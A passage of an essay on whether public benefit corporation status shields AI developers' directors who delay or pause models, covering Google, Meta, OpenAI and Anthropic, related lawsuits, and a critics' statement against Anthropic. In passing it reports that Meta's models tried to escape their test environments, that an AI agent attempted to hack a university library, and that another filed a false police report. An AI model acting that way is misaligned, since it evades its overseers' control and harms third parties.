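Google and Meta have also held models back, although neither is a PBC. In May 2022 Google published a paper on Imagen, which turns text into pictures, but did not release the code or a public demo because of the risk of misuse. It announced its LaMDA chatbot in 2021 but did not offer the public a rival to ChatGPT until 2023, partly because its leaders worried about the company's reputation. In June 2023 Meta announced Voicebox, which can imitate a person's voice, but withheld the model and its code because of possible misuse.

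Google and Meta had motives as mixed as Anthropic's. A chatbot that invented facts could have damaged Google's search business, and voice fraud would have brought Meta more trouble with regulators. Still, neither company's directors needed a charter that mentions humanity to hold back a release.

Events in the summer of 2026 are somewhat better evidence that legal form matters. When Anthropic disclosed its training pause, Nolan counted it as the second leading developer to do so, after OpenAI, and both companies are PBCs. Meta had reported that its models also tried to escape their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), but it had apparently not announced a pause.

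Four companies are too few to support a conclusion, and these four differ in many other ways. OpenAI and Anthropic had the most embarrassing incidents and were about to ask the public for money. Their founders had also spent years warning about AI, and would probably have been more cautious than Mark Zuckerberg under any statute. Fear of losing their seats also cannot explain why directors at Google or Meta did not pause, because the founders of both companies hold enough votes to protect them.

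OpenAI's behaviour before it became a PBC is a better comparison, because it involves the same company and chief executive. In July 2025 Sam Altman postponed the release of a model that people could download and run themselves. Somatirtha, in *OpenAI Pulls Brakes on Open-Weight AI Model*, quotes him saying the company needed time "to conduct further safety testing". This was the model's second delay, three months before the restructuring. The delay cost OpenAI little, since it was giving the model away, but it shows that the company would postpone a release for safety under its old contract as well.

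### Who has sued

No shareholder appears to have sued any of these companies, or publicly threatened to, for delaying, restricting or pausing a model. A private letter to a board or a request for its records could easily have escaped notice.

A lawsuit by customers has come closer to challenging caution. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow down together, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued within a week. They argue that competitors illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly, which makes a paid subscription worth less. In his essay, Amodei had acknowledged the antitrust problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver.

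PBC status does not protect directors against this suit. Section 365 covers what directors owe their own company and its shareholders, and a board cannot justify an illegal agreement with competitors by saying it was good for humanity. The law protects directors better when a developer pauses alone, because there is no such agreement, but the developer then risks losing customers to rivals who keep going.

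Other plaintiffs want the companies to be more cautious. On November 12, four nonprofits asked a California court to stop Anthropic and OpenAI, along with Google, Meta and SpaceX, from building their most advanced models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) accuses all of them under the same state law. Its examples include an AI agent's attempt to hack a university library and another agent's false report to the Philadelphia police. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the complaint supports its case by quoting warnings from the companies' own executives. No defendant had responded by the day after the filing.

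### Why the shareholders' silence proves little

Supporters of the PBC could argue that its legal protection deterred lawsuits because shareholders' lawyers read section 365, saw that they would lose, and advised their clients against suing. The rule that plaintiffs must own at least 2% of an unlisted company would have further discouraged them. This explanation is hard to rule out because nobody can observe a lawsuit that was deterred. But if it were right, shareholders of ordinary corporations should have sued over similar decisions, and Google's shareholders do not seem to have sued over Imagen or LaMDA.

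Directors may also never have needed the protection, because the business judgment rule already covers an ordinary delay at any Delaware company, and every decision described here had a plausible business reason. A lawyer who would decline such a case against Google would also decline it against Anthropic, even without section 365.

Shareholders may also have lost too little from any decision to make a lawsuit worthwhile. Anthropic restricted one model and paused training on others in 2026, yet investors valued it at $965 billion in May and, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), $1.5 trillion in November. A shareholder whose stake had grown by half in six months would struggle to persuade a judge that caution had hurt the company. It might have grown faster without the pauses, but that would be very hard to prove.

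The lack of suits is only weak evidence about whether PBC status protects directors. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a decision of this size has a 5% chance of provoking a shareholder suit at an ordinary corporation and a 2% chance at a PBC. Anthropic and OpenAI have made about five such decisions, counting the 2022 delay, the Mythos restriction and the three pauses. The chance that all five would pass without a suit is about 90% at a PBC (0.98⁵) and about 77% at an ordinary corporation (0.95⁵). So even if PBC status cut the risk by more than half, we would most likely see no suits under either legal form.

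Some shareholders may still sue. Delaware courts generally allow about three years to sue directors for breaching their duties, so it is probably too late to challenge the 2022 decision but not the 2026 ones. A much longer pause, during which rivals took Anthropic's customers and its stock fell, would be a far better test of the protection. If shareholders stayed silent, or sued and lost because of the safe harbor, the protection would deserve some of the credit.

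### The charge that Anthropic is not safe

Anthropic's most prominent critics accuse it of too little caution. On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's stock began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also says the company uses "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public, and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

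More than a thousand people had signed within a week, including AI safety researchers and people who want AI built as fast as possible, two groups that rarely agree. The organisers' more specific charges, listed in *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026), are that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

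The charge about the pause commitments is accurate. However, the statement's claim that Anthropic "quietly" weakened its pledges is unfair if it refers to the pause commitments, because the company changed those in a published policy. The charge about racing is harder to judge. Anthropic has long argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, careful developers should be among the leaders. That might be true, but the company would have a strong financial reason to believe it even if it were false.

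Anthropic does not seem to have replied to the statement directly. It had answered a similar accusation in September from a researcher who resigned and said the company was "gambling with our lives". A spokesperson says in City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* that Anthropic has "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and has always been open about the risks. The company also pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its Responsible Scaling Policy, from which it had removed the promise to pause.

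The statement makes no legal claim and does not mention that Anthropic is a PBC. Even if its signatories bought enough stock to sue, they would have trouble turning it into a lawsuit. Directors who discussed the dangers of self-improving AI and decided that humanity was better off with Anthropic in the lead would probably meet the statute's requirements and qualify for the safe harbor, even if they were badly wrong.

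Oliver Hart, a Nobel prize-winning economist, signed the statement. He and Luigi Zingales partly blame broken social commitments on directors who misunderstand their duties. Anthropic's directors plainly know that they need not maximise profit, and they were legally free to keep the company's promise to pause, an expensive safety commitment. The company still dropped it because its competitors had not made the same promise. This does not refute Hart and Zingales, who offered only a partial explanation, and it does not show that PBC status is useless, because an ordinary corporation might never have made the promise or might have dropped it sooner.
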